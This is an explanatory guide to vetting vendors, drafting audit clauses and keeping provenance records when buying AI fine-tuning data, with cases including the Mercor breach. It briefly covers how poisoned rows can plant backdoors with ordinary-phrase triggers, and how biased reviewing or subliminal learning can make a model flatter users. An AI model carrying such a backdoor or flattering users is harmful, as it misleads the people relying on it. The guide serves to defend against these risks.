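# Due Diligence and Warranties When Buying Third-Party Fine-Tuning Datasets

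## What a buyer receives and what can be wrong with it

Companies that develop AI models buy much of the data they use to fine-tune them. The sellers include annotation firms that hire people to write and grade answers, brokers that license existing collections, and makers of synthetic data (text that a model has produced). The buyer usually receives a set of files holding thousands of short examples, often with little information about who wrote an example, what material it came from, or who else holds a copy. Due diligence is the checking a buyer does before committing to a purchase. A warranty is a promise in the contract that a stated fact about the data is true, with a remedy if it is false. Both are long established in sales of goods and companies, but faults in a dataset may not show until someone has trained a model on it.

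Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already works. A developer first trains a language model on a very large body of text, which leaves it able to continue almost any passage, and then trains it again on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour it wants. In the simplest case each example is a prompt with a good answer. The training program computes how probable the model makes each successive token of that answer (a token is a word or a piece of one) and adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, to make the answer more probable. For a prompt $x$ and an answer with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, it reduces the loss

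$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. Other fine-tuning datasets hold rankings of answers, or tasks with a grading scheme, in which case the model makes its own attempts and training reinforces the ones that score well. Nothing in the formula separates what the buyer wanted from an answer and whatever else the answer contains. A wrong date, a writer's habit of flattering the reader and a phrase that an attacker planted all pull on the weights in the same way.

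### Four kinds of purchase

In bespoke work, the vendor recruits people to produce examples to the buyer's order. TechCrunch's *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share* reports that early vendors hired contractors in poorer countries for fairly simple labelling, but AI labs now want experts. Recruiters advertise up to $400 an hour for attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers, according to Bloomberg figures cited in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). The experts do more than write answers. One vendor, Mercor, also supplies grading criteria and simulated workplaces for AI agents, according to Contrary Research, which studies private companies for investors.

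Mercor, which began as a recruiting start-up, gives some idea of the sums involved. Cory Weinberg and Julia Hornstein, working from the company's financial documents, reported in The Information in July 2026 that its gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of the year, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of that, roughly $560 million, came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. Its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Around two-thirds of revenue goes to the contractors, according to a Chinese summary of the same reporting by 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. The total includes revenue from evaluating models as well as supplying data to train them, and it covers only one firm in a market where Scale AI, Surge AI and Handshake AI sell similar services. Investors seem to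 expect the trade to grow. In November Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), announced a $750 million funding round at a valuation of $20 billion in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*.

A buyer who licenses a collection gets data that already exists. Developers who want a model to draft a particular kind of legal contract, or to help design drugs, find very little suitable material on the public internet and have to license it, according to a Fortune (2024) article on Human Native, a marketplace for such data. *The One-Year-Old Startup Notching Data Deals For Model Makers* (Mascarenhas) describes how brokers such as Protege link model makers with organisations that generate data in the course of other business. The buyer gets the material sooner than if it had commissioned it, but had no say in how it was made.

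A newer product is working records, the emails, chat logs, documents and code that a company leaves behind. Buyers want them because they show how people get a job done. 财联社's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), a Chinese newswire report on Mercor's search for start-ups that have closed or found an acquirer, describes an example in which a support ticket notes that an employee cannot log in, engineers discuss the cause on Slack, an email gives the fix, and the code repository holds the change. Mercor offered up to $300,000 for the internal records of Warmly, a maker of AI agents, eight days after Warmly announced its sale to HubSpot. Warmly was still operating, and its founder refused. According to the same report, Protege's data deals have reached $100 million or more so far in 2026, compared with about $30 million at the same point in 2025.

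Most sales of this kind are small. One founder netted about $25,000 for his code and expected perhaps $15,000 more for his workspace data, according to Newsroom America's digest of a magazine investigation, *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026). SimpleClosure, which brokered the sale, had handled more than 150 such deals on its platform by October. The magazine also noted that no company has released tests comparing training on such archives with the alternatives, so buyers have no public measurement of the benefit they are paying for. Spirit Airlines, which shut down in May 2026, is the exception on price. Google agreed to pay $10 million for about 100 million of its emails and half a billion Teams messages, and a bankruptcy judge approved the sale on November 17 (Smalley, 2026, *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*). Mercor lost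 with a bid of $7.5 million, according to *公司倒闭后，如何靠卖员工数据赚钱* (2026), an account of the auction by the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, which calculates the winning price as 1.67 cents a message.

The last kind is model-generated data. The vendor sends prompts to an existing model, called the teacher, and sells its answers, perhaps after filtering or editing them. The model that the buyer trains on this data is called the student. The answers cost far less than an expert's would, and the vendor can make as many as the buyer wants. But the student also learns the teacher's mistakes and mannerisms, and the teacher's owner may forbid customers to train competing models on the teacher's output.

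Vendors and their datasets don't always fit neatly into one of these categories. Mercor sells both off-the-shelf and bespoke data, and a dataset that a vendor describes as expert-written may contain a good deal of text that a model drafted.

### One example, from writer to buyer

Suppose a developer wants a model to answer small businesses' legal questions. It agrees to buy 50,000 prompt-and-answer pairs from one vendor for $2 million. The vendor will deliver them in ten lots of 5,000, and the developer will accept or reject each lot as a whole. The vendor has two subcontractors. One recruits lawyers, who write prompts and answers. The other has a language model draft answers, which hired reviewers then correct.

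In this invented purchase, each pair costs $40 and each lot costs $200,000. If two-thirds of the money reaches the people who do the work, as at Mercor, about $27 of the price of each pair pays for labour. That buys four minutes of a lawyer's time at $400 an hour, or about 36 minutes of a copywriter's time at $45 an hour, the starting rate in one recruiter's advertisement. The buyer can therefore work out before opening a file that highly paid lawyers did not write 50,000 careful answers from scratch. Either the writers earn much less than the top rates, or they work very fast, or a model does much of the drafting.

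Real supply chains have at least as many links. Katya (a pseudonym), one of the workers in The Verge's *The laid-off lawyers and PhDs training AI to steal their careers*, followed an advertisement from a recruiter called Crossing Hurdles to Mercor, where an AI interviewed her. She joined several hundred people writing prompts, ideal answers and grading criteria, and each task took several hours. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*, the Chinese version of the story by 科技迷M (2026), reports that her work then went to reviewers and that her managers called the buyer only "the client". Mercor was once a subcontractor itself. According to Felicis, a venture firm that has invested in Mercor, the company hired more than 1,000 engineers for Scale AI, which dealt with the labs, and the engineers soon complained of missed pay and a badly run platform. Workers in that position have little reason to take care over their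 answers, and the lab may never hear of the dispute.

One prompt in the invented purchase asks whether a café owner may dismiss a waiter who has been off sick for six weeks. If the pair comes from the first subcontractor, a lawyer short of time may paste in an advice note from a former firm, or ask a chatbot and tidy up the reply. If it comes from the second, the teacher model may get the notice period wrong, and the answer will carry over the model's general manner along with the error. A reviewer, who can't see where the text came from, corrects the grammar and perhaps misses the wrong notice period. The vendor then merges the two streams, removes the workers' names and job numbers, checks for duplicates and stores the files. Anyone who can read the store can copy the data, and anyone who can write to it can add or alter rows. The buyer receives the pair as one row with two columns, the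 prompt and the answer.

By then, three other companies hold the most important facts, if anyone kept them. Provenance is the documented history of the data, including where each part came from, who or what made it, what happened to it afterwards and under what rights. Acceptance is the buyer's agreement that a lot is good enough to take and pay for, normally given after a test that the contract sets out. An indemnity is the vendor's promise to cover the buyer's losses from a stated event, such as a copyright claim by the lawyer's former firm.

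### Four classes of defect

Defects in rights come first because reading the data does little to expose them. The vendor may lack the copyright owner's permission, the people whose words or personal details are in the data may never have consented, or the material may be confidential. The pasted advice note is, if anything, better written than the examples around it. A reader may occasionally notice a letterhead or a client's name, but the absence of these doesn't prove that the vendor had the right to use the material. This is a current risk for bespoke work. Mishra (2026), relaying a Wall Street Journal story in *Mercor offers to buy people's past work materials to train AI*, reports that in April 2026 Mercor was offering to pay people for materials from their past jobs, many of them probably subject to confidentiality agreements and intellectual property law.

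Consent is the harder problem with working records. Spirit's flight attendants' union objected to the sale to Google and relented only after Google agreed to leave out health data, drug and alcohol test results, disciplinary records and identity documents, and to let an independent assessor review the removal of identities. Even then, Smalley reported, the head of a privacy company warned that someone could link the remaining details back to individuals. A person reading one message at a time would miss this risk because it comes from combining details across messages.

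Careful reading can reveal faults in quality. A competent lawyer who reads the answer about the waiter, for example, will catch the wrong notice period. But at five minutes a pair, reading all 50,000 would take about 4,200 hours, and at $400 an hour it would cost nearly $1.7 million, not far short of the price of the data. A reader who sees only a few hundred rows will miss near-duplicates scattered across ten lots, though software finds them easily. Machine-written answers that the vendor sold as human work are harder to detect, since fluent answers of either origin can look the same. Whether something is a fault also depends on how the data will be used. Typing errors and abandoned threads would spoil a set of ideal answers, but Ali Ansari, whose company micro1 sells simulated workplaces to AI labs, argues in beSpacific's *AI’s New Training Data* that accurate tests of a model need the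 noise of real offices.

A dataset can have two kinds of security defect: it can leak, or someone can tamper with it. A leak may give a competitor data the buyer thought was exclusive, or expose the people in it, and it leaves the buyer's copy unchanged. In March 2026 attackers reached Mercor's systems through malware in LiteLLM, an open-source software library, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Poisoning means deliberately altering data so that a model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a particular trigger is present, such as a certain phrase in the prompt. Someone who reads the affected rows may spot a crude attempt, such as a nonsense string that recurs in unrelated questions. If the trigger is an ordinary phrase and each answer is sensible on its own, reading is unlikely to help.

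The classes overlap here, because a backdoor gets in through a security failure and does its harm through the model's behaviour. But data can also teach a model unwanted behaviour without any attacker. Suppose the reviewers in the hypothetical purchase prefer answers that agree with the business owner. Each answer may be defensible, and a lawyer checking them one at a time would pass them, yet the trained model may tell café owners what they want to hear. Someone who reads a few hundred answers has a fair chance of noticing this pattern if they are looking for it, but probably not if they are checking only for legal problems. For some of the model-generated pairs, even looking for the right pattern would not be enough, because of subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a teacher model's trait from data with no visible connection to that trait.

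## Vetting the vendor and securing audit rights

Reading a dataset exposes few of its defects, so a buyer has to learn what it can from the people who made it. Before signing, while the vendor still wants the sale, the buyer can ask how the vendor works and insist on proof, but after signing, the buyer can inspect only what the contract allows.

### What to ask before signing

A buyer should ask about owners and subcontractors first, because a bad answer can end the talks before anyone spends time reviewing server settings. *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) notes that Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in June 2025. OpenAI, xAI, Google and Anthropic are also Scale customers, according to the privacy group noyb. All four compete with Meta, and an order for training data shows fairly plainly what a company wants its next model to do. The buyer should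 therefore ask for a list of the larger shareholders, the directors they appoint, and any agreement that gives a shareholder access to the vendor's information.

The buyer needs the vendor's recent accounts and the share of its revenue that comes from its largest customers. A vendor that loses one of three big customers may stop paying its workers. If the vendor fails, a liquidator may sell its files, as happened with Spirit's emails, and those files would include customers' instructions and perhaps copies of their datasets. The accounts also give some idea of whether the vendor could pay damages.

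The buyer wants each subcontractor's legal name, country, type of work and share of the examples. In the hypothetical purchase of legal answers, the lawyers' work and the machine-drafted text need different checks. A vendor may object that its subcontracts are confidential, but it can black out the prices and show the signed copies so that the buyer can check whether the vendor's promises bind the firms that do the work.

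Loeb & Loeb's *60 Seconds on Tech & Sourcing*, a law firm's note on AI products with several suppliers, recommends mapping which companies touch the customer's data, and where, and preferring closed enterprise models to public ones at every level. The note is about chatbots and similar tools, but its advice also applies to data work. For example, a lawyer who pastes the buyer's prompt into a public chatbot has both disclosed the prompt and had a machine answer it.

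Recruitment is hard to check because the person a vendor screened may not be the person who does the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training, with advertisements that show the dashboard of an account on Outlier, Scale AI's platform for freelancers. A buyer who pays for work by lawyers may therefore get work by someone who bought a lawyer's account. Useful evidence would be last quarter's figures for applicants, people accepted, and accounts closed for sharing or resale. The vendor should also produce the record of the professional licence check and the date of the last identity check for twenty workers whom the buyer picks at random, though it can replace their names with codes.

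The vendor should have a written rule on whether workers may use AI, for which steps, and with which models. A total ban is hard to enforce, so the buyer learns more from asking how many breaches the vendor found last quarter, how it found them, and what it did with the affected examples than from reading the rule. If a vendor with several hundred workers found none, it probably didn't look. If the vendor allows drafts written by a model, the buyer needs that teacher model's name and version, which should be in the dataset's documentation.

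The buyer should ask separately who can read the files and who can change them, since only those who can change them can poison the data. The answer should cover accounts used by subcontractors and by software. The buyer should also watch an administrator pull up the history of one row on the spot, showing who made each edit and when. This is much stronger evidence than a policy document, which a vendor can adopt from a template without changing its practices.

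A vendor that serves competing labs has to keep each lab's work separate. A simple test is to log in with an account from one customer's project and try to open another customer's files. The buyer should also ask whether the same staff work for competing labs, because a project manager who writes grading instructions for two rivals carries ideas between them regardless of file permissions.

Finally, the buyer asks the vendor to list its security incidents, lawsuits by workers, regulators' inquiries and customer suspensions over, say, the past three years, and to supply any forensic reports. The buyer then does its own search of court records and the press. A disclosed incident needn't rule the vendor out, but the buyer should be seriously concerned if it finds one the vendor left off the list.

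### Matching the checks to the use

Doing all this properly might take several weeks, which would be absurd for a $25,000 archive of a dead start-up's code. The main consideration is how much harm the finished model could do if the data were bad. A rough scale might look like this:

| Intended use | Checks before signing | Audit rights |
|---|---|---|
| Research model that only the buyer's own team will use | Written answers on ownership, rights in the data and past incidents | A right to ask follow-up questions |
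| Public product, such as a legal assistant for small businesses | All seven checks, with documents and a live demonstration of access controls | Records on request and one routine visit a year |
| Agent that can spend money, change code or operate other systems | All seven checks at the vendor and every subcontractor, with tests by the buyer's engineers | Access to logs at any time and a visit after any incident |

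Price is a poor guide to which row applies. A cheap dataset showing how an agent should handle passwords deserves more attention than an expensive set of poems. Priorities also depend on the type of purchase. A buyer who licenses an existing collection tells the vendor very little, so keeping customers' information separate matters less and the vendor's title to the material matters more.

A research team may buy a dataset after light checks, and a year later colleagues who don't know how little it was checked may put it into a product. To prevent this, the buyer can store a note of the checks with the files.

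### The Mercor breach

Mercor's breach in March 2026 is a real failure on which to test these questions. The attack began two suppliers away from Mercor. On March 19 attackers compromised Trivy, a program that scans software for security flaws, according to the Datadog timeline in TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages*. The makers of LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to AI models, ran Trivy in the automated process that builds and publishes their software.

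In *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, describe what they think happened next. They had not fixed which version of Trivy their process used, so a compromised copy got in. Every step shared one environment, which also stored the long-lived passwords for publishing LiteLLM. The attackers could use those passwords to publish their own versions.

They put two malicious versions on PyPI, the public repository for Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the packages went up at 10:39 UTC on March 24 and stayed up for about 40 minutes. Their code appears to have searched each machine for passwords, cloud credentials and similar secrets and sent them to an outside address. LiteLLM has 97 million downloads a month, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). That averages about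 90,000 in 40 minutes, though many of those would have been older, safe versions. According to Data Phoenix's *Mercor is the most recent victim of a cyberattack*, researcher Callum McMahon investigated because a bug in the malware crashed his computer, and without that bug the attack might have gone unnoticed for days or weeks.

Mercor confirmed at the start of April that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM supply chain attack. The extent of its data loss is less certain. Smalley's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* reports that Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have hundreds of gigabytes of Mercor's data. Nolan's (2026) *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* puts the claim at as much as four terabytes. The Next Web, drawing on court filings and the hackers' claims, breaks the larger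 figure down into 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents. The data may include the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people. According to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*, Mercor later acknowledged in a public notice that the incident had compromised sensitive personal data.

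The evidence is weaker on whether the labs' own material leaked, which is what data buyers would most like to know. According to Nolan, reports that customers' datasets and project details had leaked were unconfirmed. The Next Web, following a story in Wired, wrote that the breach may have exposed the labs' data selection criteria, labelling instructions and training strategies.

Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely because of that possibility. A Meta spokesman confirmed the pause in a news report excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors data handling*. OpenAI investigated but kept its projects running.

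The contractors sued almost at once, and Lisa Gill filed a class action on April 1. HR Dive counted at least four such cases in the same California federal court that month, and Hausfeld, the law firm that published *Mercor Data Breach*, filed one on April 21. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* reports that plaintiffs also accuse Mercor of monitoring contractors' computers and sharing the results with clients, using recorded interviews to train AI, and training clients' models on material that other companies may own. Mercor strongly disputes these claims and calls them speculative. If the claim about other companies' material is true, Mercor's customers bought data with defective rights.

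Mercor's customers probably could not have found the faults in LiteLLM's publishing process beforehand. They had no obvious right to inspect it, and a list of Mercor's subcontractors is unlikely to have included an open-source library. Even a direct question might have drawn a reassuring answer, because LiteLLM did scan its software for security flaws, but the attackers got in through the scanner.

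Mercor's own systems were a more promising place to look. LiteLLM explains that the users who escaped included anyone who had "pinned" the library, meaning that they had told the installer to fetch only one particular earlier version. If the malicious package reached Mercor in the usual way, at least one of its machines accepted a new version within hours of its release, either directly or because another package called for it. That is an inference, since Mercor did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the hackers' claims. The buyer's engineer could check for pinning by asking to see the file that lists package versions, which takes a few minutes to read.

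Pinning would not stop every attack. It is more useful to ask what an intruder could open with the passwords stored on a single server. If those passwords open the source code, the user database and three terabytes of interviews, the vendor's access controls are too loose, however the intruder got the passwords. Because deleted files can't be stolen, a customer could also have asked why Mercor kept the recordings and identity documents, and for how long.

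The reports describe copying but don't mention altered training data. Still, a stolen database password may let an intruder change data as well as read it. A customer who received files in the weeks after March 24 had good reason to ask Mercor to compare them with copies made before that date.

### Monitoring and workers' rights

Some of the evidence buyers want comes from monitoring people as they work, and workers have begun to object. On October 27, 2026, noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, each on behalf of one Outlier worker. The complaints went to the data protection authorities of France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. According to Rijo, noyb alleges that trackers from companies such as TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook ran on workers' devices while they worked, that workers had to pass repeated facial checks by the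 verification firm Persona, and that Scale left requests for personal data unanswered. Scale has no main establishment in the EU, so no single regulator takes the lead and the four authorities could reach different conclusions. None has ruled yet. Scale told The Register that the claims are unfounded and inaccurate, and that Outlier discloses its practices and requires contributors' consent.

Outlier also records workers' screens on some projects, using a tool separate from the trackers. Popular AI (2026) reviewed Scale's notice about the tool in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*. The tool captures an image about once a minute, and sometimes video, and can pick up other browser tabs, private notifications and details about third parties. Scale normally deletes the images after seven days and the video after 90. Workers can lose their account or pay after an automated detection,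 in severe cases based on a single image. Scale defends the monitoring as a way to prevent fraud, protect clients' confidentiality and keep payments accurate, and says contributors switch the recording on themselves.

Scale's public reply stresses that workers agree to its practices, but in the notice it justifies screen recording by "legitimate interests" rather than consent. This ground under the GDPR requires a company to weigh its needs against the rights of the person. A worker can refuse the recording, but then can't do paid sessions on that project. European Commission guidance requires consent to be freely given, so Scale may have been wise not to rely on it. The case for recording therefore depends largely on how much the checks achieve, including for the buyer.

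Some ways of tracking workers are more useful to a buyer than others. A facial check can catch someone who has bought another person's account, and a screen image can show a chatbot open beside the task, but a TikTok tracker does not improve the answers. A buyer could reasonably ask for identity checks at irregular intervals, and for screen recording on projects where copied answers would do real damage, while requiring the vendor to keep advertising trackers off the pages where people work.

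The buyer has little use for the recordings themselves. At four minutes a pair and one image a minute, 5,000 pairs would produce about 20,000 images, and a buyer that copied them would hold personal data about people it had never dealt with. A table showing the time spent on each pair, any AI tool detected and the reviewer's decision would be more informative and less intrusive.

### Drafting the audit clause

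An audit right is a contractual right to inspect the vendor's records, premises, systems or subcontractors. Loeb & Loeb observes that customers usually want broad rights to make sure their data is secure, while vendors try to narrow them. A buyer of training data who copies a clause written for data security may be able to inspect the vendor's security systems but not find out who wrote the answers. The clause should therefore cover how the vendor made the data as well as how it protects it, and should name the records to be inspected: worker screening, task instructions, edits, access logs and enforcement of the rules on AI. The right should also last beyond delivery, perhaps for three years after the final lot, because some faults appear only after a model is trained and used.

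Ten working days' notice is reasonable for a routine audit visit, but if a vendor deletes screen images after seven days, as Scale does, every ordinary image from before the notice will be gone when the auditor arrives. The audit clause should require the vendor to stop deleting relevant records as soon as it receives notice. After a security incident, two days' notice is plenty.

Besides one routine audit a year, the buyer should have the right to an extra audit after a breach, a rejected lot, the arrival of a new owner or subcontractor, a credible complaint from a worker, or unexplained behaviour in a model trained on the data. Without these triggers, a buyer that used its annual audit in February would have no right to return if something went wrong in March.

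The most valuable records are the work logs and the raw submissions, which show what each worker sent in before reviewers changed it. The delivered row contains only the final text. If the log for the answer about the café waiter showed that 600 words were pasted in at once, twenty seconds after the worker opened the task, the buyer would know that the worker didn't write the answer during the task, but not whether it came from a chatbot or from a former firm's advice note. For such checks to be possible, the vendor has to give each pair an identifier at the start and keep it through merging and delivery. The records can use a code in place of the worker's name.

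Audit rights that cover only the vendor are of little use if subcontractors did the work. In the hypothetical purchase, the buyer should insist on direct access to the firm that recruits the lawyers, but it is unlikely to get the same access to the company that owns the teacher model. Loeb & Loeb notes that audit rights often do not extend to foundation model providers, and suggests that the vendor at least make good-faith efforts to enforce its own audit rights against subcontractors, or pass on any reports the model providers make available. The buyer would therefore be able to trace the machine-drafted pairs only as far as the subcontractor's record of what it sent to the model and what came back.

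It is fair for the buyer to pay the audit costs and for the vendor to reimburse them if the auditor finds a serious breach. The contract should define "serious" with a number, such as missing work logs for more than 2% of the pairs examined, or the parties will argue about it later. An audit that takes two people two weeks at $250 an hour costs $40,000, or 2% of the $2 million purchase. Auditing each of the ten lots that way would cost a fifth of the price of the data, so most buyers would do one audit and wait for a trigger before doing another.

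Vendors can reasonably resist audits because they owe confidentiality to their other customers. No lab wants a rival's staff inside a system that holds its instructions. The audit clause can limit the buyer's staff to the buyer's own projects and have an outside auditor inspect shared systems, reporting conclusions without showing the underlying files. If the vendor still can't produce one customer's records without exposing another's, it has failed the check on separation.

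Finally, the contract should require the vendor to correct any faults the auditor finds. The vendor might have ten days to propose a remedy and thirty to carry it out, then pay for a second check. It should also replace any delivered examples that those faults affected. Meanwhile, the buyer should be able to suspend orders and payments. Meta was able to pause its work with Mercor, but a smaller customer that has promised to take ten lots needs a written right to do so.

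### Who carries out the audit

Auditors from the buyer's own staff know what the data is for and can investigate odd results from the trained model. But they are the auditors the vendor's other customers least want it to let in. If ten customers each send a team, the vendor spends much of its year hosting audits.

A shared independent auditor would ease both problems. Five customers could split the $40,000 bill at $8,000 each, and the auditor could examine systems that hold everyone's files. But competing labs would have to agree on the questions, and they would probably favour security, which they all care about, over whether a particular set of legal answers came from lawyers. It also matters who appoints the auditor, because one that the vendor chooses and pays has a reason to keep the vendor happy.

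A buyer's cheapest option is to accept a certificate or report the vendor already has. In the United States this is usually a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls under standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every SOC 2 examination covers security, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months, so it is much better evidence.

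A SOC 2 report doesn't assess what a dataset contains. Its processing integrity criteria cover whether a system handles data completely and accurately, so a system can meet them and still deliver a record that states the wrong notice period. A good Type 2 report may help a buyer judge whether former employees lose their access promptly, but it won't help with copyright, machine-written answers or bias that the reviewers introduced.

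Even on security, a report is only as reliable as the examination behind it. In March 2026 an anonymous customer of Delve, a start-up that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports and similar certifications, accused it of faking the process. Writing in *Delve*, deepdelver (2026) alleged that the company supplied invented evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place, and drafted the auditors' conclusions before any independent review. The auditors then allegedly signed nearly identical reports for different clients. This would break the basic rule of independence, that the party that sets up the controls can't also vouch for them. The customer also alleged that more than 99% of Delve's clients over six months had used one of two audit firms.

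According to deepdelver, Delve denied everything when its clients asked and attributed the accusations to jealous competitors. Deepdelver is anonymous and plainly angry, which is a reason for caution, but did provide a link to a collection of leaked reports that readers can compare for themselves.

LiteLLM was a Delve customer, and Data Phoenix reports that it had obtained security certifications through Delve before the March attack. LiteLLM's own report may not have been one of the copies, and an honest examination might not have prevented the breach. SOC 2 does not prescribe rules as specific as pinning a scanner's version, so a conscientious auditor might have missed the problem. Still, the case gives buyers reason not to treat a supplier's certificate as an answer to the question about access controls. Food buyers have had similar trouble with plants that passed their audits.

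A buyer can test a certificate in an afternoon. It can look up the audit firm's licence, call the person who signed, and ask which tests the firm designed itself and how many days they took. It can also pick three controls from the report and have the vendor demonstrate them. Delve supplied deepdelver's company with a public security page that listed a penetration test (an authorised attempt to break in), but the company had run only an automated scan. A request for the test report would have exposed that. A low price can also be a warning sign. Delve first quoted the company $15,000 for SOC 2, then came down to $6,000 and added a second certification, ISO 27001, and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the whole fee had gone on the penetration test, it would have covered only $30 an hour.

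## Provenance records and how to test them

An auditor can inspect only what someone recorded at the time. If a subcontractor drafted answers with a language model in March and didn't record the version, nobody may be able to identify it in October, even with a broad audit clause. The contract should therefore specify, before work starts, what the provenance record must contain. The buyer should then check some of the entries against the supporting documents, because a completed form, like a written policy, doesn't prove that the vendor did what it describes.

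### What the record should contain

The vendor can record some facts just once, because they apply to the whole dataset. These include the vendor's legal name, each subcontractor's share of the examples, the intended use, any restrictions on use, and whether another customer has a copy. The vendor should also list every filter it ran and how many examples each one removed. If a filter removed 40% of a subcontractor's examples, the rest may have problems too.

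In a bespoke purchase, though, most of the important facts differ from row to row, so each row needs its own entry for source, creator, date, licence or consent, edits, filters, reviewer and hash (a short fingerprint of the text, explained below). If a model wrote the answer, the creator entry gives the model's provider, name and exact version.

A machine-drafted answer also needs a record of both the question in the delivered row and the full instruction that the subcontractor sent to the teacher model, which may not be in the delivered data. If the subcontractor told the model to take the business owner's side, the buyer can learn from the instruction why a whole stream of answers is flattering, without reading any of them.

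Here is a record for the pair about the café waiter in the invented purchase, supposing that the answer came from the second subcontractor:

| Field | Entry | Evidence the vendor should hold |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Lot 3, pair 1187 | Task log, with the number assigned when the task opened |
| Source of the question | Vendor's own list of questions, written by its staff | Dated copy of the list |
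| Creator of the answer | Teacher model, with provider, name and version | Provider's usage log or invoice |
| Instruction to the teacher | Full text, 212 words | Saved request and the model's raw reply |
| Date | March 9, 2026, 14:02 UTC | Same request |
| Rights | Provider's terms as of March 9; transfer of rights from subcontractor to vendor | Copies of both |
| Edits | Reviewer changed 31 words on March 11 | Version history |
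| Filters | Passed duplicate check and personal-data check | Filter log, with software versions |
| Reviewer | R-58, no legal qualification | Contract and screening record |
| Hash | 64-character fingerprint of the final question and answer | None needed, since the buyer can recompute it |

The notice period in the answer could be wrong even if every line of this record is accurate. But the buyer now knows from the record that a machine drafted the answer and no lawyer reviewed it, which is reason enough to have a lawyer read some of the answers in that stream. The line on rights also matters because model providers change their terms, so the vendor needs a copy of the terms that applied on the day the answer was generated.

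The provenance records need little storage. At 5 kilobytes each, all 50,000 would fit in 250 megabytes. The vendor's task software can fill in most of the fields automatically.

Asking for facts is more useful than asking for conclusions. IBM learned this while testing a metadata standard from the Data & Trust Alliance, a consortium of large companies. The draft included a question about whether data was anonymised, which a developer can't answer without knowing several legal definitions of the word. In *Optimizing data governance with the Data & Trust Alliance Data Provenance Standards* (2024), IBM recommended asking for the name of the privacy tool instead. Similarly, "reviewer R-58 changed 31 words" is more useful to a buyer than "human-reviewed".

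### The formats on offer

Buyers can use an existing format. The oldest one still commonly discussed is the datasheet, which Gebru and colleagues proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets*. The dataset's maker gives written answers to a list of questions about why the dataset exists, what it contains, how it was collected and what it should not be used for. A person can learn a good deal from a candid datasheet, but software can't easily check one, and it describes the dataset as a whole. *Croissant* (2024), which introduced a machine-readable successor, lists datasheets among several earlier proposals.

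IBM and 18 other business users drew up the Data & Trust Alliance's standards. Bobbitt's talk *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI* lists the eight areas they cover: source, lineage (what has happened to the data), legal rights, privacy, recency, data type, intended use and restrictions. Bobbitt co-chairs the committee that has taken over the work at OASIS, which publishes open technical standards.

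The reported benefit is speed. OASIS's *Call for Participation*, the committee's founding charter, cites IBM tests in which the time needed to clear a dataset for use fell by 58% for third-party data and 62% for IBM's own. IBM acknowledged that other improvements to its technology and processes also contributed, and faster clearance isn't evidence that the records were true.

The charter provides for tags on databases, tables and columns but doesn't mention rows. This is a limitation for the invented purchase, where lawyers' answers and machine drafts are in the same column. A buyer who wants to use the standard should have the vendor deliver each subcontractor's work as a separate table.

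The OASIS version is also late. The charter's target for publishing final standards was the end of 2025, but the first committee draft is dated May 7, 2026, and OASIS's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC's Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) opened it to public review until June 12. Bobbitt's *OASIS DPS TC approval needed for Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0* (2026) shows six votes for the draft, from three people at Cisco, two at Blue Street Data and one at IBM. A contract that relies on this draft should name its version and date, since the text may change.

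Croissant, a structured metadata file that accompanies a dataset, is much more widely used. MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium, maintains it. According to MLCommons (2026), 700,000 datasets carry it, and repositories such as Hugging Face and Kaggle embed it in their pages. The Open Data Institute reports more than 800,000 on Hugging Face alone. These numbers mostly reflect public repositories, which can generate a basic file from information they already have. MLCommons describes only "growing community interest" in similar records for collections from data companies.

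Croissant 1.1, released in January 2026, can record provenance at any level from the whole dataset down to a single value. An example in MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) attaches an annotator's identity to each label in a table of images. A vendor could do the same for each legal answer. Croissant can also express conditions of use, such as a ban on commercial use, in a form that software can check.

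A valid Croissant file must have a name, description, licence, web address, creator, publication date and list of files, but it can leave out provenance entirely. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2025) found that few dataset submissions used Croissant's optional Responsible AI extension, which covers collection methods, biases and sensitive content. For 2026 the conference made that information compulsory, and the track's chairs said they would flag submissions without it (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*). A buyer can likewise require the optional fields it wants by listing them in a schedule to the contract.

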